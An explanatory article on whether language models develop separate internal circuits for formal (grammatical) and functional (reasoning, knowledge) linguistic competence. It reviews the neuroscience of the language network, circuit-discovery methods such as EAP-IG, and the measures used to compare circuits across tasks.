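# Whether language models separate formal and functional linguistic competence into distinct internal circuits

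## Formal and functional competence, and the evidence from the brain

A large language model is a neural network that learns to predict text. Given a stretch of words, it assigns a probability to every word, or piece of a word, that might come next. Predicting well requires grammar, for example to favor "are" over "is" after "the keys to the cabinet". It also requires knowledge beyond grammar, such as the link between France and Paris needed to complete "the capital of France is". Cognitive scientists call the command of a language's rules and patterns *formal linguistic competence*. They call the other abilities people need to use language in the world, such as reasoning, knowing facts and following a story, *functional linguistic competence*. In the human brain, the two seem to rely largely on different regions. Ordinary language models are not designed with such a division, but researchers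 are asking whether training produces one.

The distinction in this form comes from *Dissociating Language and Thought in Large Language Models* (Mahowald, Blank and colleagues, 2024). The paper argues against two mistakes, both of which treat language and thought as one thing. The first is to conclude that a machine must be good at thinking because it writes fluently. The second is to conclude that a chatbot is a bad model of language because it gets a sum wrong.

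Mahowald and colleagues define formal competence as the capacities a person needs to produce and understand a given language. These include knowing which strings could be words, how parts of words combine, which words fit which slots and how words make sentences. Functional competence consists of abilities that people need when they use language for some purpose but that are not specific to language. Both kinds of competence divide into subdomains, and Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) turned several of these into tests for models in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* Most of the examples below come from that paper or from Mahowald and colleagues.

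| Competence | Subdomain | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Formal | Word forms | "There was one trult. Now there are two trults." |
| Formal | Syntax | "The dogs in my bedroom are asleep" (not "is asleep") |
| Formal | Lexical semantics (word meaning) | "Roses are a type of flower." |
| Functional | Formal reasoning | "The war lasted from 1842 to 1851" (the end must come after the start) |
| Functional | World knowledge | "Not all birds can fly." |
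| Functional | Situation modelling | "Arthur doesn't own a dog. The dog is brown." (a failure: there is no dog) |
| Functional | Social reasoning | "It is cold in here", as a request to close the window |

### Finding the language network

Evidence from the brain motivates the distinction between formal and functional competence. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks changes in blood oxygen as a stand-in for neural activity. Researchers use it to find language areas with a *localizer*, a contrast between two sets of stimuli that picks out the regions responding to one ability. Fedorenko, Ivanova and Regev (2024), in *The language network as a natural kind*, describe the usual version. A volunteer in the scanner reads sentences such as "nobody could have predicted the earthquake" and strings of pronounceable nonsense such as "u bizby acworrily mape las pome". Both involve looking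 at letters and sounding them out, but only the sentences have words and grammar. The researchers select the areas that respond more strongly to the sentences, which takes a few minutes of scanning.

Researchers locate the language areas separately in each person. These areas lie in roughly the same place in most people, along the side of the left frontal and temporal lobes, but their exact position and shape vary, and regions with quite different functions lie right next to them. Averaging many brains together point by point therefore mixes language areas in some people with reasoning areas in others, which blurs the boundary between them. Fedorenko and colleagues think this partly explains why earlier studies so often found that language overlapped with other functions.

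The choice of stimuli matters much less. Comparing speech with the same speech played backwards identifies the same brain areas, and so does comparing a familiar language with an unfamiliar one.

Once the language areas are located, the volunteer does other tasks in the scanner while the researchers measure activity in those areas only. In the results Fedorenko and colleagues report, the areas respond at least twice as strongly to language as to any non-linguistic input or task. Music does not engage them, although it has rich hierarchical structure. Arithmetic, logic puzzles, working memory tasks and reasoning about what other people believe produce little or no response. Computer code borrows letters and words from ordinary language and has its own recursive grammar. Even so, *Computer code comprehension shares neural resources with formal logical inference* reports only low and variable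 overlap between code and the language network, although the overlap is large enough that the language system may still play some part.

These areas make up what neuroscientists call the *language network*, and two of its properties matter in the search for a counterpart in a machine. First, grammar and word meaning do not occupy separate parts of the network. Every area responds to both, and the network even responds more to grammatical nonsense ("The flumpy blork was clooding in the meaves") than to lists of non-words. This suggests that the brain has one shared system for formal competence rather than a set of specialized parts. Second, the network processes language only up to about the level of the sentence, since a list of unconnected sentences activates it as strongly as a coherent passage does.

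Keeping track of a story therefore happens elsewhere, probably in the default network, which follows narratives whether or not they are in words. Mahowald and colleagues assign formal reasoning to the multiple demand network, a set of regions active in many kinds of difficult tasks, and reasoning about other people's minds to a theory of mind network. Understanding language still requires functional competence. Casto, Ivanova and colleagues (2025), in *What Does It Mean to Understand Language?*, argue that understanding a text includes building a rich mental model of the situation it describes, as well as extracting its surface meaning.

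### What people can do without grammar

Brain scans show which regions are active during a task, but not whether those regions are necessary for it. To test this, researchers study people with aphasia, the loss of language after brain damage.

Varley, Klessinger and colleagues (2005), in *Agrammatic but numerate*, studied three men, S.A., S.O. and P.R., with large lesions on the left side of the brain. They tested the same structural demands in language and mathematics. "The man killed the lion" and "The lion killed the man" contain the same words and are distinguished only by grammar, just as 59 − 13 and 13 − 59 contain the same numbers in a different order. Brackets in a sum play the role of an embedded clause.

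| Test (maximum score) | S.A. | S.O. | P.R. |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken reversible sentences (100; chance is 50) | 49 | 32 | 38 |
| Written reversible sentences (100; chance is 50) | 42 | 43 | 49 |
| Subtraction in both orders (40) | 40 | 35 | 37 |
| Division in both orders (40) | 37 | 34 | 38 |
| Sums with structural brackets (64) | 45 | 52 | 43 |
| Matching a spoken word to a picture (66; chance is 16.5) | 60 | 61 | 60 |

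All three men could tell which number to subtract from which, although none could tell from a sentence who killed whom. They scored lower on problems with brackets, but very few of their errors (four, one and two) came from ignoring the brackets and working from left to right. The men therefore handled mathematical structure without using their ability to handle sentences.

Varley and colleagues leave two explanations open. Language and mathematics may have separate machinery for structure in the adult brain, or they may share one mechanism, which the lesions cut off from language but not from numbers. The difference matters for the comparison with models, because under the second explanation the two abilities do share a part. The last row of the table shows that the men still understood most single words. Word meaning belongs to formal competence, so the study shows that calculation survives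 the loss of grammar, but not that it survives the loss of formal competence as a whole. The study also concerns adults who had learned arithmetic long before, and number words may well help children acquire it.

The three patients are also not typical of people with aphasia. *Evaluation of the SWAN Game‐Based Approach to Re‐Building Numeracy Skills in Aphasia*, a study of a training game, cites extensive research showing that a high proportion of people with aphasia have substantial trouble with numbers. *Lesion-symptom mapping reveals differential relationships between language and precise versus approximate numeracy* notes that the most severe numerical deficits occur with global aphasia, which affects both speaking and understanding. These findings probably don't defeat the argument that the two abilities are separate. A stroke destroys whatever tissue it reaches, and language areas lie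 close to areas with other functions, so the two deficits would often occur together even if the abilities were entirely separate. It is much harder to explain how a person could lose one ability and keep the other if both depended on the same tissue.

People with semantic dementia, a degenerative disease, show the opposite pattern. They can still speak but lose knowledge of the world, such as the usual colour of a pumpkin, and the loss shows even when the test uses pictures. Together with aphasia, this is a *double dissociation*, in which damage in one place impairs ability A and spares B, while damage in another place does the reverse. Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson (2024), in *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought*, argue for such a dissociation between language and thought in general.

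Evidence from patients also shows that a brain region can be active during a task without being needed for it. Judging the meaning of pictures activates the language network to some degree in healthy people, yet patients with severe aphasia do the task without impairment.

### The critics

Many neuroscientists reject all or part of this picture. Murphy and Woolnough (2024), in *The language network is topographically diverse and driven by rapid syntactic inferences*, agree with Fedorenko and colleagues that the rear of the temporal lobe may be the most critical part of the network. But they object to relying heavily on fMRI to establish selectivity and to treating the network as a single uniform unit. fMRI measures blood flow, which lags behind neural firing by seconds, so two areas that do different things for a fraction of a second each could look the same. That would weaken the claim that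 the network is internally uniform more than it would weaken the boundary between language and arithmetic, where the differences are large. Fedorenko and colleagues can also point to recordings from electrodes inside the skull, which do not have this lag and show that the neural populations that combine words also process the meanings of single words.

Forkel and Hagoort (2024), in *Redefining language networks*, go further and call the idea of a single, unified language area or network "a misconception". They point to the thalamus, where a stroke often disturbs word meaning, and to the cerebellum. They also argue that the localizer, which contrasts sentences with pseudowords, is good at finding regions that process syntax but poor at finding more distant regions that process meaning. Some of this disagreement is about what to call language. Forkel and Hagoort use the word for everything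 that happens when one person talks to another, including the inference that "it is cold in here" means "close the window". Fedorenko and colleagues agree that this takes several networks but reserve the word for one of them. The two sides have moved a little closer on anatomy. MIT's *The brain’s language network is more extensive than previously thought* describes language regions in the cerebellum and hippocampus as well as the cortex, though all of them together fill only about 5 percent of the brain's volume.

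The strongest objection is that the evidence is circular. In *Language is widely distributed throughout the brain*, Drijvers, Small and Skipper (2025) argue that researchers define the language network by its response to language, then test the same regions and conclude that the network responds to language. They add that averaging over thousands of points inside each region exaggerates its selectivity.

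The circularity charge seems only partly fair. Fedorenko and colleagues define the regions with one portion of the data and measure them with another, and the definition does not guarantee that regions which respond more strongly to sentences than to nonsense will respond weakly during algebra. Stanford (2026) also reports on an analysis of more than 1,900 scans in which researchers identified each person's language network from connectivity between regions, without any linguistic contrast. This makes it hard to dismiss the network as an artefact of the localizer, but it does not answer the complaint about averaging. Regions that work as a unit could in principle still do more than one job.

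Hanna and colleagues take the hypothesis from neuroscience and test whether it holds in language models. They make no claim about the brain, so their results do not depend on whether the critics are right about the thalamus.

### Where the line is hard to draw

Mahowald and colleagues propose defining formal competence as the computations that the human language network carries out. The boundary between formal and functional competence then becomes an empirical question, and it is awkward in places.

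*Hypernymy* is the relation between a word and the word for a broader category, as in "a rose is a flower". Hanna and colleagues class it as lexical semantics, and so as formal. But the sentence also states a fact about plants, and someone could show they know that fact by sorting photographs, without using words. Mahowald and colleagues count getting meaning out of words and their combinations as formal, and general conceptual knowledge as functional. The rose example could fall under either. If hypernymy turned out to share machinery with the recall of facts in some model, this would be weak evidence against separation, because the task may have been misclassified as formal.

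Pragmatics, the skill of working out what a speaker means beyond the literal words, draws on both the language network and other brain regions, so Mahowald and colleagues allow that some kinds of pragmatic reasoning are formal and others functional. Discourse is also hard to classify, because linguists count the structure of a conversation or story as part of language, but the language network does not process it.

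### The hypothesis for language models

In 2024, the performance of language models seemed to fit the human division fairly well. One model, trained on about as much text as a child might hear, chose the grammatical sentence of a pair 86% of the time on BLiMP, a grammar benchmark on which people score 89%. Functional skills lagged far behind. Mahowald and colleagues cite GPT-3, which could add two-digit numbers but struggled with three digits, and models that fell below chance on a theory of mind test after researchers added simple controls. They suggested that predicting the next word is enough to master formal competence but perhaps not functional competence, and that models that use language as people do would need, or at least benefit from, separate mechanisms for the two.

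Mahowald and colleagues described two ways to separate formal and functional competence in a model. Engineers can build the separation in, for example by joining a language model to a calculator, a memory store or a planner. The separation can also emerge when the network is trained as a whole and forms specialised parts because specialisation helps, which they call *emergent modularity*. They considered the built-in route safer, but granted that a system without modules could in theory behave the same way.

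Language models no longer show the weak functional performance that motivated the distinction between formal and functional competence. Hanna and colleagues noted in 2025 that intensive further training after the text-prediction stage had markedly improved models' reasoning. By late 2026, the strongest models were proving theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades.

The hypothesis can therefore no longer explain why models reason badly, but it may still describe how they work internally. Training may have produced separate machinery for formal and functional competence, which would be part of why the models improved. They may also have improved without it, in which case separation was never necessary for competence, however well it describes people. Test scores cannot distinguish between these possibilities, so researchers have to examine the models' internals. van Dijk,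 Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models*, point out a further difficulty with testing. A person with aphasia can show thought without language by composing music, but researchers usually test a model's reasoning by giving it sentences to read, so the test also measures language.

### What there is to look at inside a model

Nearly all current language models are *transformers*. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a long list of numbers. This list passes through a stack of layers, each of which adds its output to the list rather than replacing it. The running total is called the *residual stream*, and it gives each part of the model the sum of what all the earlier parts have produced.

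Each layer contains *attention heads* and an *MLP block* (for multi-layer perceptron). Attention heads carry information between positions in the text. For example, when the model is predicting the verb after "the keys to the cabinet", a head can bring forward the information that "keys" is plural. The MLP block processes each position separately by passing its numbers through a large set of hidden units, the *MLP neurons*. After the last layer, the model converts the total into a score for each possible next token.

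Language models develop some division of labour without anyone designing it. Hanna and colleagues list earlier work that found some attention heads that specialise, though imperfectly, in particular grammatical relations, and others that continue a repeated pattern. Researchers disagree more about the role of the MLP blocks. Some treat them as a store of facts, while others have found that they perform task-specific functions.

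Researchers can look for separate formal and functional parts of a model at several scales: *components* (attention heads or whole MLP blocks), *edges* (connections through which one component's output feeds a later component), or single MLP neurons. Most look for a *circuit*, a small part of the model that suffices to reproduce its behaviour on one task. The scale can affect whether they find a separation, because a grammar task and an arithmetic task may depend on the same MLP block but use different neurons within it.

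## How a circuit is found and how two circuits are compared

To find which parts of a language model make a verb agree with its subject, researchers can start with a sentence that stops just before the verb, such as "The keys on the cabinet", which should continue with "are". They pair this *clean input* with a *corrupted input*, "The key on the cabinet", which should continue with "is". *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) used 2,000 such examples, with varied sentence structures, to study agreement in GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with 117 million parameters.

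The pair works much like the localizer in a brain scanner. Comparing the two sentences cancels out anything the model does identically for both, such as processing the word "cabinet", and leaves its response to the number of the subject. The choice of corrupted input therefore largely defines the task. *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), illustrates this with the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", which should continue with "Mary". If the corrupted sentence swaps in a random name, the task becomes choosing the right name over a random one, rather than producing the right name.

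The researchers also need a continuous metric for how well the model does, because disturbing one small part of a model may weaken its preference for an answer but rarely flips the answer. Before a model produces probabilities, it gives every possible next token a raw score, called a *logit*. One such metric is the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is", which is positive when the model favors the plural and negative when it favors the singular. Agreement has many correct answers ("are", "have", "were"), so Hanna and colleagues added up the probabilities of all the plural verbs and subtracted those of the singular verbs. Zhang and Nanda compared such metrics and found that probability differences can hide components that work against the right answer, so logits are the usual choice when there is only one right answer.

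### Testing one edge at a time

Researchers represent a transformer as a graph. The nodes are the model's input, attention heads, MLP blocks and final logits, and an edge runs from every node to every later node. Because each node receives the sum of all earlier outputs, an experimenter can change what component *u* sends to component *v* without changing what *u* sends to any other component.

*Activation patching* measures how much an edge matters. Researchers run the model on the corrupted sentence and save every component's output. They then run it on the clean sentence, but replace the output sent along one edge with the saved output from the corrupted run. If the metric falls from 4 to 1, that edge carried much of the information about the subject's number. If the metric stays at 4, the edge does not matter for this task, at least on its own. The change in the metric is the edge's *indirect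 effect*, which researchers average over many pairs of sentences.

The trouble is that each edge needs its own run of the model, and GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges. With 500 pairs of sentences, one task takes more than 16 million runs, even in this very small model. Larger models have more edges, and each run takes more compute.

### Estimating every edge at once

*Attribution patching* replaces all these runs with an estimate based on gradients. A gradient states how much the metric would change for a tiny change in some number inside the model, and a single backward pass through the network yields the gradients for all the nodes together. The estimated effect of corrupting the edge from *u* to *v* is

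score(u → v) = (z′ᵤ − zᵤ) · ∇ᵥM(s)

Here zᵤ is the output of *u* on the clean sentence *s*, and z′ᵤ is its output on the corrupted sentence, so the bracket gives the change that patching would make. ∇ᵥM(s) is the gradient of the metric M with respect to the input of *v*, on the clean sentence. The dot means multiplying each change by the matching gradient and adding the results. Suppose the output of *u* were two numbers, corruption changed them by −1.5 and +0.5, and the gradients were 2 and 0.4. The score would be −3.0 + 0.2 = −2.8, so corrupting this edge is predicted to lower the metric by 2.8.

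Scoring every edge in the model takes two forward passes and one backward pass, however many edges there are. The scores can be inaccurate because the gradient gives the slope only at the clean sentence. The slope there can be tiny even when the full change to the corrupted value would make a large difference, and the formula then gives an important edge a score near zero.

Hanna and colleagues fixed this with integrated gradients, an older technique for working out which input words matter to a model. Their version, *edge attribution patching with integrated gradients* (EAP-IG), averages the gradient over several points between the two sentences:

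score(u → v) = (z′ᵤ − zᵤ) · (1/K) Σ ∇ᵥM(e′ + (k/K)(e − e′)), summed over k = 1, 2, …, K

The first bracket is the same as before. The symbols e and e′ stand for the embeddings of the clean and corrupted sentences, which are the lists of numbers that represent the tokens when they enter the model. These numbers can be blended, even though no text lies halfway between "keys" and "key". With K = 5, the model processes blends that are 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% clean. If the slope is flat at the clean end but steep along the way, the average still reflects the steep part. With K = 1, the formula reduces to ordinary attribution patching.

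With five steps, the method is about five times slower than attribution patching but still much faster than testing each edge. Integrated gradients usually need 20 to 300 steps, but Hanna and colleagues found that any number above 2 produced about equally good circuits on the three tasks they checked. They suggest that few steps are enough because the model's internal representations of a clean and a corrupted sentence are already close together.

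### From scores to a circuit

The researchers build the circuit from the highest-scoring edges. They can take the top *n*, but this often leaves partly connected components, such as one that sends output into the circuit but receives nothing from it. Hanna and colleagues therefore also used a greedy search, which starts at the model's output and repeatedly adds the highest-scoring edge that leads into something already in the circuit. They then pruned whatever remained unconnected.

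They rank edges by the absolute value of the score because some components push the model away from the right answer. Leaving these components out would give a circuit that performs better but describes the model less well.

The next step is to check that the circuit can do the task. The researchers run the clean sentence again, this time sending corrupted values along every edge *outside* the circuit. The input to each node is then

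input to v = (sum of zᵤ over edges in the circuit) + (sum of z′ᵤ over all other edges)

A circuit typically contains no more than about 5% of a model's edges, so nearly all the traffic in the model now comes from "The key on the cabinet". If the model still prefers "are", the few clean edges must carry what it needs. *Faithfulness* puts this on a common scale:

F = (circuit score − corrupted score) / (clean score − corrupted score)

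If the whole model scores 4 on the clean sentences and −4 on the corrupted ones, and the circuit scores 2.8, then F = (2.8 + 4) / (4 + 4) = 0.85. A faithfulness of 0.85 does not mean 85% accuracy. In this example, a circuit with no preference between "are" and "is" would score 0 and have a faithfulness of 0.5. Values above 1 are possible and suggest that the circuit leaves out edges that work against the right answer.

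Researchers often look for the smallest circuit with a faithfulness of at least 0.85. Raising faithfulness further means adding many edges that each contribute very little. This rule holds faithfulness constant across tasks but lets circuit size vary, which complicates comparisons between circuits.

Plain attribution patching worked poorly on agreement. In GPT-2 small, the circuits it selected with 100 or 200 edges consisted entirely of dead ends, so pruning left nothing, and the circuits stayed completely unfaithful until they reached 1,000 edges. The method had missed one crucial edge, from the input to the first MLP block. EAP-IG gave that edge a high score and found faithful circuits with far fewer edges. Across six tasks, EAP-IG's circuits were at least as faithful as those from attribution patching, though exact activation patching still did better on some tasks. In the task with Mary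 and John, circuits from exact patching quickly passed 0.8 faithfulness, while both approximations levelled off at about 0.6 when scored on the logit difference.

### Removing the circuit, or everything else

Faithfulness tests whether a circuit is *sufficient*, meaning that it can do the task without help from the rest of the model. Researchers test whether it is *necessary* by disabling only the circuit and measuring how much performance falls.

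A circuit can pass one of the two tests, necessity or sufficiency, and fail the other. If a model has two independent routes to the right verb, either is sufficient and neither is necessary. If all of a model's abilities depend on one MLP block, that block is necessary for agreement but far from sufficient. The sufficiency test has no real counterpart in neurology, because no injury leaves a person with only their language network.

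Both tests depend on *ablation*, replacing a unit's activation with something uninformative, and there are several ways to do it.

*Zero ablation* sets the activation to zero. This is simple, but activations in a working model are seldom zero, so later components receive inputs unlike any in training and may fail for that reason alone. A drop in performance therefore does not prove that the unit mattered to the task. *Mean ablation* uses the unit's average activation over many inputs. This disrupts the model less, but the average can still be a value the unit never takes. For example, a unit that takes one value for singular subjects and another for plural ones would be set to something in between. *Corrupted-input ablation*, the kind used in activation patching, avoids this problem by using the unit's activation on the corrupted sentence, a value the unit does take.

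Corrupted-input ablation is better than zero ablation at isolating what is specific to a contrast, but it may leave out general machinery that two tasks both need. This matters when the question is whether two abilities share machinery. If a component does exactly the same work for "The keys on the cabinet" and "The key on the cabinet", the difference z′ᵤ − zᵤ is zero, so its score is zero, however badly the model would do without it. Zero ablation would detect that the model depends on the component.

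### Comparing two circuits

For example, a model with 10,000 edges might have a grammar circuit of 100 edges and a reasoning circuit of 300, with 60 edges in both.

The most common measure of overlap is *intersection over union* (IoU), the number of shared edges divided by the number of edges in either circuit. Together, the two circuits contain 100 + 300 − 60 = 340 different edges, so the IoU is 60/340, or 0.18. This value is low partly because the circuits differ in size. Even if the whole grammar circuit lay inside the reasoning circuit, the IoU would be only 100/300, or 0.33.

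*Recall* avoids this by dividing the number of shared edges by the size of one circuit. The reasoning circuit contains 60 of the 100 grammar edges, a recall of 0.6, while the grammar circuit contains 60 of the 300 reasoning edges, a recall of 0.2. Most of the grammar circuit therefore lies inside the reasoning circuit, which can't be seen from the IoU of 0.18. But recall can overstate the overlap, because a large enough circuit will contain much of any other.

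Some overlap would arise by luck. If the 100 grammar edges were a random draw from the model, 3% of them would be expected to fall among the 300 reasoning edges, which makes three shared edges. The *hypergeometric distribution* gives the probability of exactly *k* shared edges:

P(k) = C(300, k) × C(9,700, 100 − k) / C(10,000, 100)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. The numerator counts the ways to pick *k* edges from inside the reasoning circuit and the remaining 100 − *k* from outside it, and the denominator counts all the ways to pick 100 edges. Adding up the probabilities for *k* = 60 and above gives the chance of an overlap at least as large as the one observed. That chance is extremely small.

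This baseline is easy to beat. Ten shared edges would be significant (p < 0.001), even though the IoU would be less than 0.03. Unlike random sets of edges, real circuits must each form a path from input to output, and some edges, such as the one from the input to the first MLP block, are often crucial. Two circuits could beat the baseline just by sharing these edges, so a significant overlap is weak evidence that two abilities share a mechanism.

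*Cross-task faithfulness* measures how well the edges in one task's circuit perform another task. Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026) describe the procedure in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* To test a reasoning circuit on agreement, they run the model on clean agreement sentences, leave the edges in the reasoning circuit unchanged, and send values from corrupted agreement sentences along all the other edges. Only the list of edges comes from the reasoning task. If the metric is −2 in the earlier example, the cross-task faithfulness is (−2 + 4)/8 = 0.25.

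For circuits of fixed size, Kisako and colleagues also divide by the faithfulness of the task's own circuit, here 0.25/0.85 = 0.29, because even that circuit does not reproduce the model's behavior perfectly. They warn that this can exaggerate transfer. The denominator is small if a task's own circuit does badly or if the clean and corrupted scores are close together, and a modest result then looks large.

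Overlap and cross-task faithfulness often agree, but not always. Hanna and colleagues (2024) compared circuits for nine tasks in GPT-2 small and found that the two measures had a correlation of 0.86 for node overlap and 0.83 for edge overlap. Much of this correlation comes from the extremes, since circuits with almost nothing in common cannot perform each other's tasks and nearly identical circuits can. Intermediate overlap predicts cross-task faithfulness poorly. For example, the circuit for hypernymy ("diamonds, and other", continued by "gems") and the circuit for naming the country of a capital city had a node IoU of 0.58. The hypernymy circuit reached a faithfulness of 0.61 on capitals, but the capitals circuit reached only 0.2 on hypernymy, a difference that no symmetric measure of overlap can predict.

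In that pair, hypernymy is classed as a formal task and capitals as world knowledge. Hanna and colleagues suggest that both require the model to retrieve a property of a word, which fits the suspicion that hypernymy falls between formal and functional competence. But the hypernymy circuit was much larger than the others and did moderately well on agreement, so its size may explain part of its success.

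Overlap is an even worse guide to whether a method has found the right circuit. For the Mary and John task, researchers had worked out a circuit by hand. The smallest circuit found by attribution patching that contained at least 90% of the hand-derived circuit's nodes had a faithfulness of zero.

*Cross-task ablation* is the closest of these measures to a brain lesion. Researchers disable the circuit for task B and measure how far accuracy on task A falls. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) summarizes the results as a *specificity gap*, the drop in a task's accuracy from removing its own circuit minus the average drop from removing other tasks' circuits. If removing the agreement circuit lowers agreement accuracy by 60 points and removing other tasks' circuits lowers it by 20 on average, the gap is 40 points. A gap near zero means that removing a task's own circuit lowers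 its accuracy about as much as removing another task's circuit does, on average.

Removing almost any large part of a model does some harm, so this kind of test needs a control. Li and Subramani also remove a random set of units from outside the circuit, matched to the circuit in its numbers of attention heads and MLP blocks. Suppose accuracy is 90% at first, 80% without the random set and 35% without the circuit. Their measure of necessity is then (80 − 35)/90 = 0.5. They use zero ablation, which has known drawbacks, but report that their conclusions also hold with mean ablation.

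### What separation would look like

If language models were organised as the brain seems to be, with one system for formal competence and others for reasoning, the measures should give roughly these results.

| Measure | Two grammar tasks | A grammar task and a reasoning task |
|---|---|---|
| IoU | High, if the circuits are of similar size | Near chance |
| Recall | High, at least for the smaller circuit | Low in both directions |
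| Cross-task faithfulness | High in both directions | Near 0 in both directions |
| Cross-task ablation | Removing either circuit harms both tasks | Removing one circuit harms the other task no more than removing random units |

Low overlap between grammar and reasoning circuits supports the hypothesis only if grammar circuits overlap more with each other. If a model had a separate circuit for every task, grammar circuits would barely overlap with reasoning circuits or with each other, and there would be no formal system. Reasoning circuits need not overlap with each other, since functional competence in people draws on several networks.

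The right-hand column may be too strict, because a model may need its grammar circuit just to process a reasoning question posed in words. The reasoning circuit would then contain much of the grammar circuit, but not the reverse. Recall would be higher in one direction than the other, as in the example with 0.6 and 0.2, and removing the grammar circuit would damage reasoning, while removing the edges specific to reasoning would not harm grammar. Hanna and colleagues use recall to check for this kind of containment in their later study of formal and functional tasks. They prefer cross-task faithfulness to IoU as a measure of how similar two mechanisms are, because it gives more weight to the edges that matter most.

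### How well the methods work

All of these comparisons assume that the circuits are roughly right. Mueller and colleagues built their benchmark to test that assumption, with fixed tasks, fixed corrupted inputs and several models. They measure faithfulness (F) at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the model's edges to all of them, and plot it as a curve. The area under the curve is the *circuit performance ratio* (CPR). It measures how well a method finds edges that help the model do the task, so higher is better. The area between the curve and the line F = 1 is the *circuit–model distance* (CMD). Closer to 0 is better, because it means the circuits behave more like the full model, including its weaknesses.

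They also trained a small model to use a circuit they had chosen in advance, so the correct circuit was known. For this model, they report how often a method scores an edge in the circuit above an edge outside it. Guessing would give about 0.5.

| Method | CMD, Mary and John task, GPT-2 small | CMD, same task, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | CMD, multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Known circuit (higher is better) |
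|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.44 |
| Exact activation patching | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| Attribution patching | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.73 |
| EAP-IG, blending inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.71 |
| EAP-IG, blending activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.81 |
| Learned mask over edges | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 | 0.74 |
| Integrated gradients, whole components | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.62 |

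The form of EAP-IG described above did best on average across all tasks and both metrics. The variant that blends activations inside the model layer by layer was competitive on CMD but slower. The learned mask, trained to keep as few edges as possible while preserving the model's behavior, needs too much memory for large models. Circuits made of whole components did worse, probably because including a component means including all its outgoing edges, even those that aren't needed.

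Surprisingly, exact activation patching, which attribution patching is supposed to approximate, performed best on GPT-2 small but badly elsewhere. Mueller and colleagues offer two reasons. The method is so slow that they ran it on fewer examples, and it tests each edge alone, although the effect of removing many edges together need not equal the sum of their separate effects. EAP-IG also scores edges one by one, so it shares the second weakness.

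The benchmark also favors corrupted-input ablation. With attribution patching on the Mary and John task in GPT-2 small, CMD was 0.03 for corrupted inputs, 0.29 for mean ablation and 0.30 for *optimal ablation*, which replaces activations with constants trained to reduce the model's performance as little as possible. Part of this advantage arises because the test also ablates with corrupted inputs.

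These ratings are encouraging, but they cover only four tasks: the one with Mary and John, arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about colors, and school science questions. None of these tests grammar, so the evidence that EAP-IG works on the formal side comes mainly from agreement and hypernymy in the 2024 paper. The result on the known circuit is also a reason for caution, because EAP-IG scored a true edge above a false one only 71% of the time. Plain attribution patching did so slightly more often, even though EAP-IG usually finds more faithful circuits.

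Later methods have improved slightly on EAP-IG. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes an open competition on the same benchmark in which three teams entered eight methods. One team averaged the scores from attribution patching, both forms of EAP-IG and a learned mask, which raised CPR on the Mary and John task in GPT-2 small from 1.85 to 2.43. A CPR that far above 1 means the circuits outperform the full model, so the method got better at finding helpful edges more than at describing what the model does. Another team resampled the data and dropped edges whose scores kept changing sign. This gave some of the best CMD scores, but on multiple-choice questions in Llama-3.1 8B it worsened CMD from 0.14 to 0.45. Arad and colleagues found no clear winner because the best method depended on the metric.

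Two good methods can also select different units for the same task's circuit. Li and Subramani compared EAP-IG with *relevance patching*, which replaces the gradient with a different signal passed backwards through the network. At the level of components, the two methods' circuits for the same task had an average IoU of 0.23, while EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks averaged 0.56. Researchers comparing a grammar circuit with a reasoning circuit therefore have to find both with the same method, or the difference between the methods may outweigh the difference between the tasks.

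## Comparing circuits across ten grammar, reasoning and fact tasks

In a study published in *Computational Linguistics* in March 2026, Hanna and colleagues used one method, EAP-IG, to find the circuits for ten formal and functional tasks in five language models, and then compared every pair of circuits. Their two main measures gave conflicting results. Grammar circuits share barely more edges with each other than with reasoning circuits, which is evidence against a single grammar network. But a grammar circuit performs other grammar tasks somewhat better than it performs functional ones, which suggests that grammar tasks have something in common.

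### The tasks and the models

Five tasks test formal competence and five test functional competence. Hanna and colleagues also ran the capital-city task in reverse, which gives eleven circuits per model. The table shows an example of each task, the change that produces the corrupted input, the circuit's average size as a share of the model's edges, and the range of accuracy across the five models.

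| Task | Clean input and answer | Corrupted input | Circuit size | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Formal* | | | | |
| Subject–verb agreement | "The keys on the cabinet" (are) | "key" for "keys" | 0.71% | 92–98% |
| Gendered pronouns | "The heroine went home because" (she) | "hero" for "heroine" | 0.40% | 98–100% |
| Negative polarity | "The customer that the managers liked has" (never) | "No customer" for "The customer" | 2.24% | 98–100% |
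| Hypernymy | "Roses are a type of" (flower) | "Diamonds" for "Roses" | 4.75% | 97–99% |
| Wug test | "First, there was one trult. Now there are two" (trults) | Two trults first, then one | 2.08% | 86–93% |
| *Functional* | | | | |
| Mary and John | "Mary and John went out. John gave milk to" (Mary) | An unrelated name for the second "John" | 3.24% | 55–79% |
| Entity tracking | "The apple is in Box F … Box F contains the" (apple) | A question about another box | 4.54% | 42–99% |
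| Colored objects | "I see an orange textbook and a red puzzle. What color is the textbook?" (orange) | Different colors and a different object | 3.00% | 55–100% |
| Greater-than | "The war lasted from the year 1842 to the year 18" (43 or later) | "1801" for "1842" | 1.05% | 87–100% |
| Country to capital | "France, whose capital," (Paris) | "Italy" for "France" | 0.99% | 93–97% |
| Capital to country | The same facts in reverse | Another capital | 1.78% | 84–87% |

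Negative polarity items are words such as "ever" and "any", which normally need a negative or similar word earlier in the sentence. English allows "No customer has ever" but not "The customer has ever". The wug test, from a 1958 study of how children learn word endings, uses invented words, so a model cannot have memorized their plurals.

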